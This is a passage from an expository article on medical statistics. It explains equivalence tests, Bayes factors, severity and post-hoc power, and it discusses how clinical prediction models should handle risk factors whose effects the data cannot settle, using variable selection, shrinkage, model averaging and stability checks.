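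These counts give an odds ratio for death of 0.99 in the first trial, with a 90% interval from 0.87 to 1.12, which lies inside the margin. In the second trial, the odds ratio for a missed cancer is 0.89, with an interval from 0.24 to 3.3. The second trial has the higher P value, but its interval includes a tripling of the odds.

The clot trial also shows why a conventional margin may be too wide. An odds ratio of 0.87 would mean about nine fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients. Many doctors would not call that negligible, so the trial would not have settled the question for them.

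### 12,000 patients instead of 200

The imaginary study of 200 patients had a 10% event rate and a factor present in 20% of patients. If the factor truly has no effect, how many patients would researchers need for an 80% chance of showing that its odds ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25?

On average, 2% of patients have both the factor and the event, 18% have only the factor, 8% have only the event, and 72% have neither. With N patients, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

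√(1/0.02N + 1/0.18N + 1/0.08N + 1/0.72N) = √(69.4/N)

The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, so the edges of the margin are 0.223 above and below zero. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The estimate itself also varies, and in 80% of studies it falls within 1.282 standard errors of the truth. For the whole interval to fit inside the margin in 80% of studies, 0.223 must equal 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors:

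standard error = 0.223 / 2.927 = 0.0762

N = 69.4 / 0.0762² ≈ 12,000

About 1,200 of these patients would have the event. The study in which researchers would commonly drop such a factor had 20.

With 200 patients, no result could pass the test. Even if the estimated odds ratio were exactly 1, the 90% interval would run from about 0.38 to 2.6. With that same estimate, a study would need about 3,800 patients to pass. The study of 875 patients, which had an 80% chance of detecting a factor that doubles the odds, could not pass either, since its interval would run from about 0.63 to 1.6 at best.

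The number of patients depends heavily on the margin:

| Odds ratios treated as negligible | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 0.67 to 1.5 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 to 1.11 | 54,000 | 5,400 |

Ruling out a doubling of the odds takes only somewhat more patients than detecting one. Equivalence studies need to be large mainly because they must also rule out much smaller effects that can still matter.

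All these figures assume that the true odds ratio is exactly 1. If it were 1.1, which is also inside the 0.8 to 1.25 margin, a study of 12,000 patients would pass only about half the time.

### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* is the number by which the data multiply the odds of one hypothesis over another. A Bayes factor of 10 for no effect means the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. On a common scale, values from 1 to 3 are weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

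The likelihood ratios earlier compared no effect with an effect of one assumed size. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers instead assume a range of possible effects, called a *prior distribution*, and weight each effect by how plausible it was before the study. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale, a formula that Pawel and colleagues give simplifies to

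Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + s²/σ²) × e^(−½z² × s²/(s² + σ²))

Here σ is the standard error of the estimate and z is the estimate divided by σ. The first part grows as the study gets larger, and the second part shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero. For the imaginary factor, the formula gives these values:

| Range containing 95% of the assumed odds ratios | 200 patients, estimate 2 | 200 patients, estimate 1 | 12,000 patients, estimate 1 |
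|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.14 to 7.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 0.02 to 50 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 26 |

An estimated odds ratio of 2 from 200 patients is almost no evidence for or against the risk factor mattering. Even an estimate of exactly 1 from 200 patients is only weak evidence that the factor does not matter, unless researchers assume that it might plausibly multiply the odds by 50.

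The last row shows that a wider assumed range makes the same data look like stronger evidence for no effect. This is because the hypothesis that there is an effect then gives much of its weight to very large odds ratios, which predict the data badly. Researchers who wanted to dismiss a risk factor could therefore assume an unreasonably wide range.

Hoekstra and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. All of them favoured no effect, but the Bayes factors ranged from 2.42 to 560.9. The clot trial had a Bayes factor of 77.7 and the CT trial 2.7. P values explained only about 8% of the variation in the log Bayes factors, and sample size predicted them much better. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) shows that the Bayes factor can often be approximated from the P value and sample size alone.

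For most of these results, the strength of the evidence depends on the prior distribution. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 39 of them. One came from a trial comparing tight with less tight control of blood pressure in pregnancy, in which 15 of 493 women lost the pregnancy under less tight control and 13 of 488 under tight control. The odds ratio was 1.14 (95% interval 0.53 to 2.45). The Bayes factor for no effect was 12.30 with the default prior that Hoekstra and colleagues used, and 1.17 with a prior on the log odds ratio.

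The default prior treats every pair of event rates as equally likely, so if the groups differ, loss rates of 3% and 60% are as plausible as 3% and 4%. Two rates near 3% therefore look like strong evidence of no difference. The second prior's Bayes factor of 1.17 is easier to believe, because the interval includes both a near halving and more than a doubling of the odds. Across all 39 results, the median Bayes factor fell from 12.30 with the default prior to 4.79 with the second. The two priors disagreed most when events were very rare or very common, and many prediction models are for rare events.

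*Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) reproduces both sets of answers by changing one setting of a third prior. So the disagreement comes from what researchers assume about likely effects, and they should report how much the Bayes factor changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### A Bayesian interval inside the margin

Another Bayesian method uses a margin called a *region of practical equivalence*. Researchers combine the prior distribution with the data to get a probability for every possible odds ratio, then find the interval containing the 95% most probable values. If the whole interval lies inside the region, they accept that the effect is negligible. If it lies entirely outside, they conclude that the effect matters. Otherwise, they leave the question open.

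This resembles the equivalence test but is stricter, because the interval is usually 95% rather than 90%. If the prior has little influence, a 12,000-patient study of a factor with no effect would pass about 67% of the time instead of 80%.

Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, point out that the conclusion can depend on the scale. Suppose the probabilities centre on an odds ratio of 0.98. The interval might run from 0.806 to 1.192 when calculated on the logarithmic scale, which is inside a margin of 0.8 to 1.25. When calculated directly on odds ratios, the same probabilities give an interval from 0.797 to 1.182, whose lower limit is just below the margin. An interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side avoids this problem because it is the same on both scales.

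The choice between these methods may matter less than their supporters think. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, simulated 25,000 data sets in each of 1,836 scenarios. They compared equivalence tests, the Bayesian interval method, and a Bayes factor that weighs effects inside the margin against effects outside it. When they set all the methods to the same rate of false equivalence findings, the chances of detecting true equivalence were almost identical, and the width of the prior hardly mattered.

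The Bayes factor needed to keep false claims to 5% ranged from 4.0 to 196.2, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior. A fixed threshold of 3 or 10 would therefore not give the same answers as an equivalence test.

### Power calculated after the study

Some researchers try to defend a null finding by calculating the study's power from its own results. They assume the true effect equals the estimate and work out how likely the study was to detect it. If this *observed power* is high, they take the null finding as good evidence of no effect.

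Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 journals recommending some form of power calculation after a study, and showed that observed power can't establish that a null finding is evidence of no effect. Observed power is determined by the P value. In a standard two-sided test, a P value of 0.06 always gives an observed power of about 47%, a P value of 0.18 gives 27%, and a P value of 0.55 gives 9%, so a null finding in such a test can't have high observed power. Treating higher observed power as stronger evidence of no effect is also backwards, because the null finding with the highest observed power has the estimate furthest from zero, relative to its standard error.

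Calculating power from a study's own results still misleads people. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* (2019) criticises a randomised trial whose investigators used this method to estimate that they had 89.7% power to detect a difference in major cardiac events.

Calculating the power to detect an effect that would matter can also mislead, although it looks more sensible. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, a study estimates an effect of 2, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is just short of significance. The study had 97% power to detect an effect of 4, but this does not show that the effect is smaller than 4. The estimate is as far from 4 as it is from zero, so the data fit both equally well.

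Hoenig and Heisey add that such a rule penalises precision. If researchers claim equivalence only when the result is non-significant and the power is high, larger studies need estimates closer to no effect to support the claim. In a study of a million patients, an estimated odds ratio of 1.02 for the imaginary factor would be significant and so fail the rule, although it would easily pass an equivalence test.

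### Severity

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, propose a measure called *severity* that uses the study's actual result. For the claim that an effect is no larger than some value, severity is the probability that the study would have given a larger estimate than it did if the effect were exactly that value. If the severity is high, a larger effect would very probably have produced a larger estimate, so the data support the claim.

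They illustrate this with an imaginary Ms Rosy, who tests whether an average is above 12. Her sample average is 12.3, with a standard error of 0.2, which is not significant because she needed about 12.4. She concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if it were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her claim has a severity of 16%. The claim that the true average is at most 13 has a severity of 99.97%.

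The same calculation works for a risk factor. In the study of lung complications after surgery, coronary heart disease had an odds ratio of 1.30, with an interval from 0.56 to 3.02, and the researchers dropped it. The claim that the true odds ratio is at most 1.25 has a severity of only 46%. Severity rises to 84% for the claim that it is at most 2, and to 95% for at most 2.6. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that heart disease does not raise the odds to much more than double, but almost no evidence that its effect is negligible.

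That 84% is much higher than the study's 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds because the estimate was well below the roughly 2.3 needed for significance. Mayo and Spanos show that, in a one-sided test, power is the lowest severity that a non-significant estimate could have.

The odds ratio of 2.6 is also the upper end of the 90% confidence interval, so severity involves no new arithmetic. It usefully gives each claim a separate grade, whereas people often treat every value inside a confidence interval as equally well supported. However, readers may mistake a severity of 84% for an 84% probability that the claim is true. Mayo and Spanos intend severity to measure how well the study tested the claim, and it does not account for how plausible the claim was beforehand.

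### Fifteen null results in cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated published laboratory experiments, including experiments on 15 effects that it treated as null. By one of its criteria, a null result counted as replicated if both the original and new results were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met this criterion.

Pawel and colleagues object that anyone can pass this test by running a small enough replication. They reanalysed the 15 pairs with an equivalence test, using a margin of 0.74 standard deviations. This margin is very generous, corresponding to an odds ratio of about 3.8 by the conversion they use elsewhere. Even so, only four pairs passed in both the original study and the replication. Only one pair had a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies.

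| Criterion, applied to both studies | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Non-significant result | 11 of 15 |
| Equivalence test, margin of 0.74 standard deviations | 4 of 15 |
| Bayes factor for no effect above 3 | 1 of 15 |

The one pair that passed the Bayes factor test narrowly failed the equivalence test, with P values of 0.06 in the original study and 0.04 in the replication. Three other pairs, all from one paper, passed the equivalence test but failed the Bayes factor test. Their samples were so large (514 in the original and 1,153 in the replication) that the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with effects inside the margin.

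The low pass rates don't depend much on the choice of margin or prior. Fewer than half of the pairs passed with any margin up to one standard deviation, and it would take a margin of more than two standard deviations for 11 pairs to pass. For 11 to pass with Bayes factors, Pawel and colleagues would have needed a prior ten times as wide as the one they used.

Most of these experiments were inconclusive. The project had chosen its sample sizes to give at least 80% power to detect effects as large as the original estimates, and samples of that size are often too small to show that an effect is absent.

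### Are margins arbitrary?

Whether a study finds a risk factor negligible can depend on the margin it uses. *Systemic Biomarkers Do Not Discriminate Psoriasis, Atopic Dermatitis and Their Coexistence* (Ribeiro and Lima Junior, 2026) compared blood markers in people with and without these skin diseases, using data on 160,782 UK Biobank participants. A marker counted as negligible if its c statistic was below 0.574 (with an equivalent limit for markers that were lower in patients). Of 48 comparisons, 38 met this criterion. With a limit of 0.555, only 26 did, and with a limit of 0.600, all 48 did.

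A limit of 0.574 is reasonable for the study's question, which was whether a marker could tell the groups apart, but it would be a poor limit for choosing predictors. The imaginary factor that doubles the odds in 20% of patients has a c statistic of only 0.56 by itself, so it would count as negligible.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, so instead of testing against one, they should report the smallest margin that the data support. In the lung infection model, drinking had an odds ratio of 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.96. Those data support the claim that drinking changes the odds by a factor of at most about 1.9 in either direction. If a larger study found the same odds ratio with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.04, the factor would be about 1.13.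 Each hospital can then judge whether an effect of that size would change its treatment decisions.

Critics reply that such a margin is merely exploratory, partly because an identical repeat of the study would fail to confirm it half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the margin should be judged by how useful its guarantee is to someone making a decision, and the smallest margin comes with the same 95% guarantee as an ordinary confidence limit. The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the 95% in advance. If they compare margins at several confidence levels and choose the most attractive, they need a different calculation, which Koobs and Koning also provide.

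Their proposal suits prediction research because hospitals use the same risk factor for different decisions, and no single margin is right for all of them. But researchers who want to claim that a factor doesn't matter should still fix a margin beforehand. Otherwise they can get a result of 1.9 and then decide that 1.9 is negligible. The 90% interval gives the smallest margin and also shows whether the result falls within the fixed one.

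### Is an effect ever exactly zero?

The other common objection is that testing the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero is pointless. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* holds that in most cases this hypothesis has no chance of being true. If so, a Bayes factor in its favour supports a claim we already know is false.

Hoekstra and colleagues reply that some effects may be exactly zero, such as the effect of homeopathic drugs compared with placebos. They also argue that zero is a convenient approximation, because a study of realistic size can't distinguish a tiny effect from zero.

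The first reply is weaker for risk factors than for treatments. A risk factor can be associated with the event through age, income or almost anything else about a patient, so few candidate risk factors are likely to have an association of exactly zero.

The second reply works as long as the study isn't too large. With 12,000 patients, the standard error for the imaginary factor is 0.076, so an odds ratio of 1.02 is about a quarter of a standard error from no effect, and no method could tell the two apart. But some databases of health records cover millions of patients. Suppose researchers estimate an odds ratio of 1.05 from a million patients. With the narrowest prior in the table above, the data are more than 400,000 to 1 against an effect of exactly zero. The 90% interval runs from 1.04 to 1.06, so the same data also show that the effect is well inside a margin of 0.8 to 1.25.

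Both results are correct, but only the second helps someone decide whether the model needs the factor. An odds ratio of 1.05 raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 10.4%, and few doctors would treat the patient differently because of that.

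## What should be done with a risk factor the data cannot settle?

If earlier research gives good reason to think that a risk factor matters, researchers should usually keep it in the model, and in a small sample they should also shrink its coefficient towards zero. If they have to leave it out because it is expensive or hard to measure, they should say so and publish the estimate, so that readers don't mistake the omission for a finding that the factor is irrelevant.

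Statisticians disagree about much of the rest. In *Multivariable model-building*, a University of Freiburg lecture, Sauerbrei and Kipruto (2026) warn students that there are many selection strategies, nobody knows the properties of any of them, and all of them have problems.

### Four options for one risk factor

If the imaginary study of 200 patients estimated an odds ratio of 2 for the risk factor, with a P value of 0.18, researchers could handle the factor in four ways.

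The researchers could keep every predictor they chose in advance, as the biostatistician Frank Harrell recommends. They would choose the predictors from earlier studies and medical knowledge, without looking at how the candidates relate to the outcome in their own data. They would then estimate all the coefficients once and remove no predictors. The uncertain factor would stay in the model with its odds ratio of 2 and its wide confidence interval.

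The researchers could use a mild form of backward elimination, which Heinze and Sauerbrei both defend. The usual threshold, a P value of 0.157, comes from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves as the model fits the data better and worsens with each added coefficient. Adding one coefficient improves the AIC only if the fit improves by more than 2 on the scale that the test uses, and a useless predictor does that by chance 15.7% of the time. With a P value of 0.18, the factor narrowly misses even this threshold, so backward elimination drops it and the model treats its odds ratio as 1.

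Researchers could keep the factor but shrink its coefficient. Ridge regression does this by penalizing the sum of the squared coefficients. The lasso, a popular alternative, penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so also selects which factors stay in the model. If researchers shrink as though 95% of odds ratios lay between 0.38 and 2.7 (the narrowest range in the earlier table of Bayes factors), the estimated odds ratio of 2 becomes 1.4.

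Finally, researchers could average over many models. They would fit models with different combinations of predictors, some including the uncertain factor and some not, then average the predictions, weighting each model by how probable it is given the data.

| Treatment of the factor | Odds ratio in the model | Predicted risk for a patient who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as estimated | 2 | 16% |
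| Backward elimination, at 0.05 or 0.157 | 1 | 10% |
| Keep it, with shrinkage | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Average models with and without it | 1.4 in one, 1 in the other | 11.4% |

(The last row assumes that the two models were equally likely before the study.)

The first prediction is right if the factor doubles the odds, and the second is right if it has no effect. Researchers don't know which is true, and if they choose the wrong prediction, it will be off by six percentage points. Shrinkage and averaging are off in both cases, but always by less than that. The choice can still change a patient's treatment. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 12% would treat a patient with the factor under the first and third options only.

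### Prediction and explanation

Whether a factor belongs in a model also depends on what the model is for. Heinze and colleagues illustrate this with a classroom data set that records body fat, which is expensive to measure directly, and simple body measurements for 251 men. The table gives the change in body fat, in percentage points, for each extra kilogram or centimetre.

| Measurements in the model | Weight | Height | Variation explained |
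|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.42 | | 38% |
| Weight and height | +0.58 | −0.59 | 54% |
| Weight and abdomen | −0.29 | | 72% |
| Weight, height and abdomen | −0.22 | −0.10 | 72% |

Height looks important in the second row and close to irrelevant in the fourth. Someone who only wants to predict body fat can drop height once they have measured the abdomen, because the predictions are about as good without it, but height may still be related to body fat. The coefficient for weight even changes sign, because each row adjusts for different variables. In the last row, it is the coefficient for men of the same height and girth, among whom the heavier ones presumably carry more muscle.

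To explain an effect, researchers have to choose the other predictors by their causal role. For example, to estimate how much smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, they should adjust for age if it influences both smoking and heart attacks (which makes it a confounder), even if its coefficient is non-significant. They should leave out narrowed arteries, because smoking does some of its harm by narrowing them, and adjusting for them would hide that part of the effect. In a prediction model, though, narrowed arteries would be an excellent predictor. However, Heinze and colleagues show that adjusting for a very weak confounder can add more random error than the bias it removes.

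Sauerbrei and Kipruto teach that the full model, which includes every candidate, is unsuitable for anyone who wants more than predictions, and that backward elimination is often suitable. Heinze and colleagues advise researchers to test a particular factor in the full model and to use selection only to produce a shorter formula. The two positions are closer than they look, because a full model with 13 overlapping body measurements describes poorly which of them are associated with body fat, but it still gives the safest P value, since nobody used the data to decide what went into it.

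### How many events does selection need?

Heinze and colleagues based their advice on the number of events per variable. Their thresholds are rules of thumb, drawn from experience, other statisticians' recommendations and some small simulations.

| Events per variable | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Do not select. Keep all the candidates and shrink their coefficients. |
| More than 10, up to 25 | Select only among predictors of unclear strength, with a threshold of about 0.157, and shrink the result or use the lasso. |
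| More than 25 | Selection may work well, though the choice of weak predictors can still be unstable. A threshold of 0.05 may be more accurate. |

Predictors with known strong effects, such as age in heart disease, should stay in the model whatever their P values. (The 2018 review puts the point at which a threshold of 0.05 becomes defensible at 25 events per variable in one place and at 100 in another.)

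Few studies have enough events to select predictors under these rules. According to *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, a simulation protocol by Theresa Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues, 196 of 236 regression models for Covid-19 used the data to select predictors. Where the papers reported both numbers, the median model began with 28 candidate predictors and ended with six. The median study had 68 events, or between two and three per candidate.

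The protocol describes how the group would test its own advice. The researchers simulate 20 candidate predictors that resemble real measurements from an American health survey. Ten of them predict the outcome, the strongest with six times the effect of the weakest, and ten have no effect. The outcome is either a measurement such as blood pressure or an event that happens to 30% or 5% of patients. The researchers then compare how well different methods find the ten real predictors in samples of different sizes. The methods include univariable screening, three forms of the lasso, and backward elimination with P value thresholds from 0.5 down to the one implied by the Bayesian information criterion, which is 0.032 with 100 patients and becomes stricter as the sample grows.

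Publishing the plan before running the test makes it harder for the group to adjust the test in favour of its own recommendations. The protocol discloses that two of the group's members also invented one of the methods being compared, augmented backward elimination. That method keeps a non-significant predictor if removing it would noticeably change another predictor's coefficient.

In results presented in March 2026, Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues compared mild, intermediate and strict variable selection methods. The methods rarely found the true model, mostly because they left out real predictors. Univariable screening could even get worse as the samples grew, and Hafermann's simulations had a similar result. The likely reason in both cases is that, with larger samples, screening admits more useless candidates that are merely correlated with real predictors.

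Finding exactly the right ten predictors is a demanding standard. If a method had a 90% chance of keeping each real predictor and a 95% chance of rejecting each useless one, all independently, it would get the whole list right only 21% of the time. A model that lacks only the weakest predictor fails this standard but may predict almost as well. The result matters more to a reader who uses the final list to judge which predictors are relevant, since the typical error was to leave out a real one.

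The confidence intervals after selection were also unreliable. In 1992, the statistician Leo Breiman called it a "quiet scandal" that researchers ignored the uncertainty from choosing a model, according to *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019). Selection often makes the coefficients of strong predictors more variable too, because their values depend on which weaker predictors stay in the model.

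Statisticians have had some success at correcting the intervals. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) tested several corrections for the lasso in models of the time until an event. Two of them usually came close to the intended 90% coverage once samples reached about 300. One was sample splitting, in which researchers choose the predictors in one part of the data and estimate the coefficients in the other. This leaves fewer patients for each step, which is a particular problem when events are already scarce. The other was the debiased lasso, which is meant to undo the lasso's shrinkage of the coefficients before the interval is calculated.

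### A comparison of 28 methods

In *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression*, Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the four options so far. In this preregistered comparison, they fitted models to 11 real data sets from different fields and simulated new outcomes from those models, so they knew the true coefficients. They ranked 28 methods by the average of the error in the coefficients and the error in the predicted probabilities.

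The ranking depended heavily on *separation*, which occurs when a combination of predictors perfectly divides the patients who had the event from those who didn't. Ordinary logistic regression then has no best estimate, because larger coefficients always fit the data better. Separation is common in small samples with many candidate predictors.

Without separation, Bayesian model averaging came first. These are some of the results, where 1 is the error of a reference method and lower is better:

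| Method | Rank | Error in coefficients | Error in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging, best version | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Keeping predictors with P < 0.05 | 18 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Backward elimination | 20 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 22 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression | 26 | 1.48 | 1.06 |

The winning version assumes a wide range of possible effects. This assumption favours smaller models for the same reason that a wide prior favoured no effect in the earlier Bayes factors.

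Most of averaging's advantage was in the coefficients. Selecting at P < 0.05 gave coefficient errors about 40% larger than averaging did, but prediction error only 1% larger. Even a 1% difference can reflect a sizeable difference in predicted risks, because prediction error was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, and most of that score is chance that no model could remove. For example, if every patient has a 10% risk and a model gives them all 15%, its Brier score is less than 3% worse than a perfect model's. Still, someone who only needs predictions has less to gain from averaging than the ranking suggests.

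With separation, the order changed almost completely. A smoothed version of the lasso came first but failed to produce a result 29% of the time. The lasso itself came second and never failed. Backward elimination gave implausibly large coefficients, and selection at P < 0.05 failed in 71% of cases. The best averaging method from the first comparison fell to 15th because its coefficients were poor, though its predictions were still reasonably good.

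Sekulovski and colleagues recommend a different version of averaging, local empirical Bayes, as the most robust choice overall, since it ranked tenth without separation and ninth with it. This advice is doubtful for a clinical prediction model because, with separation, the method's prediction error was 1.50, the second worst of all 28 methods, compared with 0.95 for the lasso. The overall ranking does not reflect this because the method estimated coefficients fairly well.

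The results call for caution for two other reasons. The preregistered plan did not include splitting them by separation, because the researchers had not foreseen how much it would matter. Also, the methods could choose the true model in every simulation, whereas in a hospital, factors nobody measured may influence the outcome.

### Inclusion probabilities

Model averaging also gives researchers a better way to report an uncertain factor. They can report its *inclusion probability*, which is the total weight of all the models that contain it. This is the probability that the factor belongs in the model, given the data and the prior assumptions.

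For the factor with an estimated odds ratio of 2 in 200 patients, the Bayes factor for no effect was 0.9 with the narrowest prior. If the factor had an even chance of belonging in the model beforehand, its inclusion probability is 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 53%, so the study settled very little. Backward elimination on the same data would leave the factor out of the results table. If earlier research had already made the factor 80% likely to belong, its inclusion probability would be 82%, and few readers would drop it.

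When the lasso sets a coefficient to zero, the zero is the solution to an optimisation problem and, as Sekulovski and colleagues point out, doesn't measure how probable it is that the predictor belongs in the model. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) describes two views of the model that treat a dropped predictor differently. In the full-model view, the predictor still has a true coefficient in the population, and researchers can estimate it and give an interval. In the submodel view, they draw conclusions only about the predictors that were selected. Most published tables follow the submodel view, so they don't support the conclusion that a missing factor has no effect, which can be assessed only under the full-model view.

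Inclusion probabilities, like the Bayes factors behind them, depend on the width of the prior. With the two wider priors from the earlier table, the 53% falls to 48% or 37%. Averaging is also inconvenient at the bedside, because a doctor usually has to enter a value for every candidate that has any weight in the average. With 20 candidates there can be more than a million models, so the software often has to search among them instead of fitting them all.

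### When shrinkage fails

Shrinkage, the standard remedy for small samples, is unreliable in those samples. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, simulated 60 situations with 3 to 50 events per variable and built models from 1,000 samples in each. On average, shrinkage made predictions less extreme and brought the calibration slope closer to 1, but the slope often varied more between samples than it did without shrinkage. Most methods also tended to apply the least shrinkage in the samples whose coefficients needed it most.

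The simplest method shows how this can happen. It multiplies every coefficient by the same factor:

shrinkage factor = (χ² − k) / χ²

Here χ² measures how much better the model fits than one with no predictors, and k is the number of candidate coefficients. A useless coefficient adds about 1 to χ² by chance, so the formula estimates how much of the fit is real. Suppose a study with ten candidates would typically get a χ² of 30, which gives a factor of 0.67. If chance exaggerates the coefficients in a sample, χ² might be 45, and the factor rises to 0.78. If chance makes them too small, χ² might be 20, and the factor falls to 0.5. The formula therefore shrinks exaggerated coefficients less, because the exaggeration also raises χ².

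Van Calster and colleagues also give the real example of a 2005 model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Its developers had 191 cancers and considered 52 coefficients, which is fewer than four events per variable. They used the same data to select predictors and applied no shrinkage. In 312 other patients, the calibration slope was 1.09, so the predictions were if anything slightly too cautious, although a model developed this way would be expected to give predictions that are much too extreme. Shrinkage would have multiplied the coefficients by 0.89 and worsened the slope to 1.22. Only 75 of those patients had cancer, so luck may explain much of this result.

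One method, Firth's correction, avoided the perverse pattern and varied little between samples, but it also shrank the coefficients very little. Shrinkage still helped on average, so these results don't favour going back to significance tests. But researchers with two or three events per variable can't rely on shrinkage to correct the model, and may do better to wait for more data.

### Checking whether the model is stable

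Researchers can use bootstrapping to check how much their model depends on luck. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and repeat the entire predictor selection on it. After doing this about a thousand times, they count how often each predictor was selected.

Heinze and colleagues did this with the body fat data, which had 13 candidate predictors and about 19 men for each. They decided in advance to keep height and abdomen in the model and applied backward elimination to the other 11, which left seven predictors in all. That exact set was selected in only 1.9% of the resamples, and the most common set in 3.2%. Wrist size was selected in 98% of the resamples and age in 85%, so their selection is fairly stable. Chest size, selected in 51%, is in the final model, and thigh size, selected in 48%, is not. Those percentages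 are too close to justify calling one relevant and the other irrelevant, but a reader who saw only the final table could easily conclude that.

The resamples also show which predictors substitute for each other. Thigh and biceps were both selected in 14% of resamples, compared with about 21% expected if their selection were independent. (The paper gives the expected figure as 19.8%, which belongs to another pair.) When the model drops one of them, it often keeps the other in its place.

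An inclusion frequency is easy to confuse with an inclusion probability. It measures how easily the selection could have gone the other way, and for a factor unrelated to the other predictors, it depends almost entirely on the P value. The factor with a P value of 0.18 would be selected in about 27% of resamples at a threshold of 0.05 and in 47% at 0.157. The 27% equals the observed power that Hoenig and Heisey criticised, and it is no better as evidence that the factor doesn't matter.

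The stability of the predicted risk matters more to patients than the list of predictors. Richard Riley and Gary Collins found that the risk predicted for the same person can vary widely between models built from different small samples. This happens even when the data aren't used to select predictors. In the 200-patient study, a model that keeps the factor will usually predict a risk between 5% and 28% for patients whose true risk is 16%, depending on which patients the hospital happened to see.

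These checks take a few lines of code, but researchers have seldom used them. Heinze and Dunkler (2017), in *Why many researchers misuse variable selection*, reviewed the 2015 articles in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the *European Heart Journal* and *Transplant International*. None of the 218 with multivariable models evaluated stability. Heinze and colleagues partly blame software that prints one final model with no estimates for the predictors it dropped. They want it to also print the full model and the inclusion frequency of every candidate.

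### What reporting guidelines ask

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, asks researchers to describe how they chose the initial predictors and whether they narrowed the list before building the model. Readers need this to interpret an omission, since a factor may have been left out because data were lacking, its P value was high or it was expensive to measure. PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction model studies, specifically asks whether the researchers avoided selecting predictors by univariable analysis. A 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, extends the tool to models that use machine learning.

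*Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* (Li, McDonald-Webb and colleagues, 2025) applied the original PROBAST to 25 studies and raised concerns about bias in all of them. Ten studies used univariable selection, only four had at least ten events per variable, and ten left out the intercept or its equivalent, which is needed to calculate a patient's risk from the coefficients.

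### Leaving a factor out because of its cost

A model that needs too many measurements is likely to go unused, however well it predicts. Li and colleagues found that seven of the 25 Parkinson's studies relied on predictors that clinics don't always have, such as brain scans, genetic tests or samples of spinal fluid. Another study built six models from smartphone data, using an app that is not available for routine care.

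Cost is therefore a good reason to omit a risk factor, and researchers can judge it without looking at P values. They can then compare the short model with the full one to see how much accuracy is lost. In the body fat data, the seven-predictor model explained 74.2% of the variation after a correction for the number of predictors, and the full model explained 74.0%. Anyone using the formula can skip six measurements with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Thigh size may well be related to body fat, even though the formula predicts about as well without it.

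Researchers might also omit a strong predictor because it becomes available too late to help. Eleven of the Parkinson's models used previous falls to predict future ones. Li and colleagues question how useful that is, since a patient who has already started to fall needs physiotherapy whatever the model predicts.

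## If a new marker does not improve a model, is it worthless?

A marker that does not improve a model is not necessarily worthless. Researchers often say that a marker "does not improve" a model because they found no difference between the models with and without it in a significance test, but the test they usually choose misses most real improvements of moderate size. Even when the improvement really is small, the marker may be associated with the disease and may change some patients' treatment.

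A null result about a marker can lead to the conclusion that the marker is not associated with the outcome, that it adds nothing once doctors know the other predictors, or that it would not change any treatment decisions. One of these conclusions can be true when another is false. Thigh size added almost nothing to the body fat formula, although it may well be related to body fat, and smoking had almost no association with the imaginary complication until the analysis took account of age. A marker can also add information to a model without moving any patient across the threshold for treatment.

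### Why the c statistic barely moves

Researchers usually measure what a marker adds by the change in the c statistic. This number is hard to move, as the imaginary factor that doubles the odds shows. The 20% of patients who have the factor have a 16% risk of the event, and the others 9%. To calculate its c statistic, pair each patient who had the event with each patient who didn't. In 25.6% of pairs, only the patient with the event has the factor, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 12.8%, only the other patient has it, and the model ranks the pair wrongly. The remaining 61.6% are ties, which count as half:

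c = 0.256 + 0.616/2 = 0.564

A factor that nearly doubles a patient's risk is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss at ranking patients, mainly because most patients don't have it.

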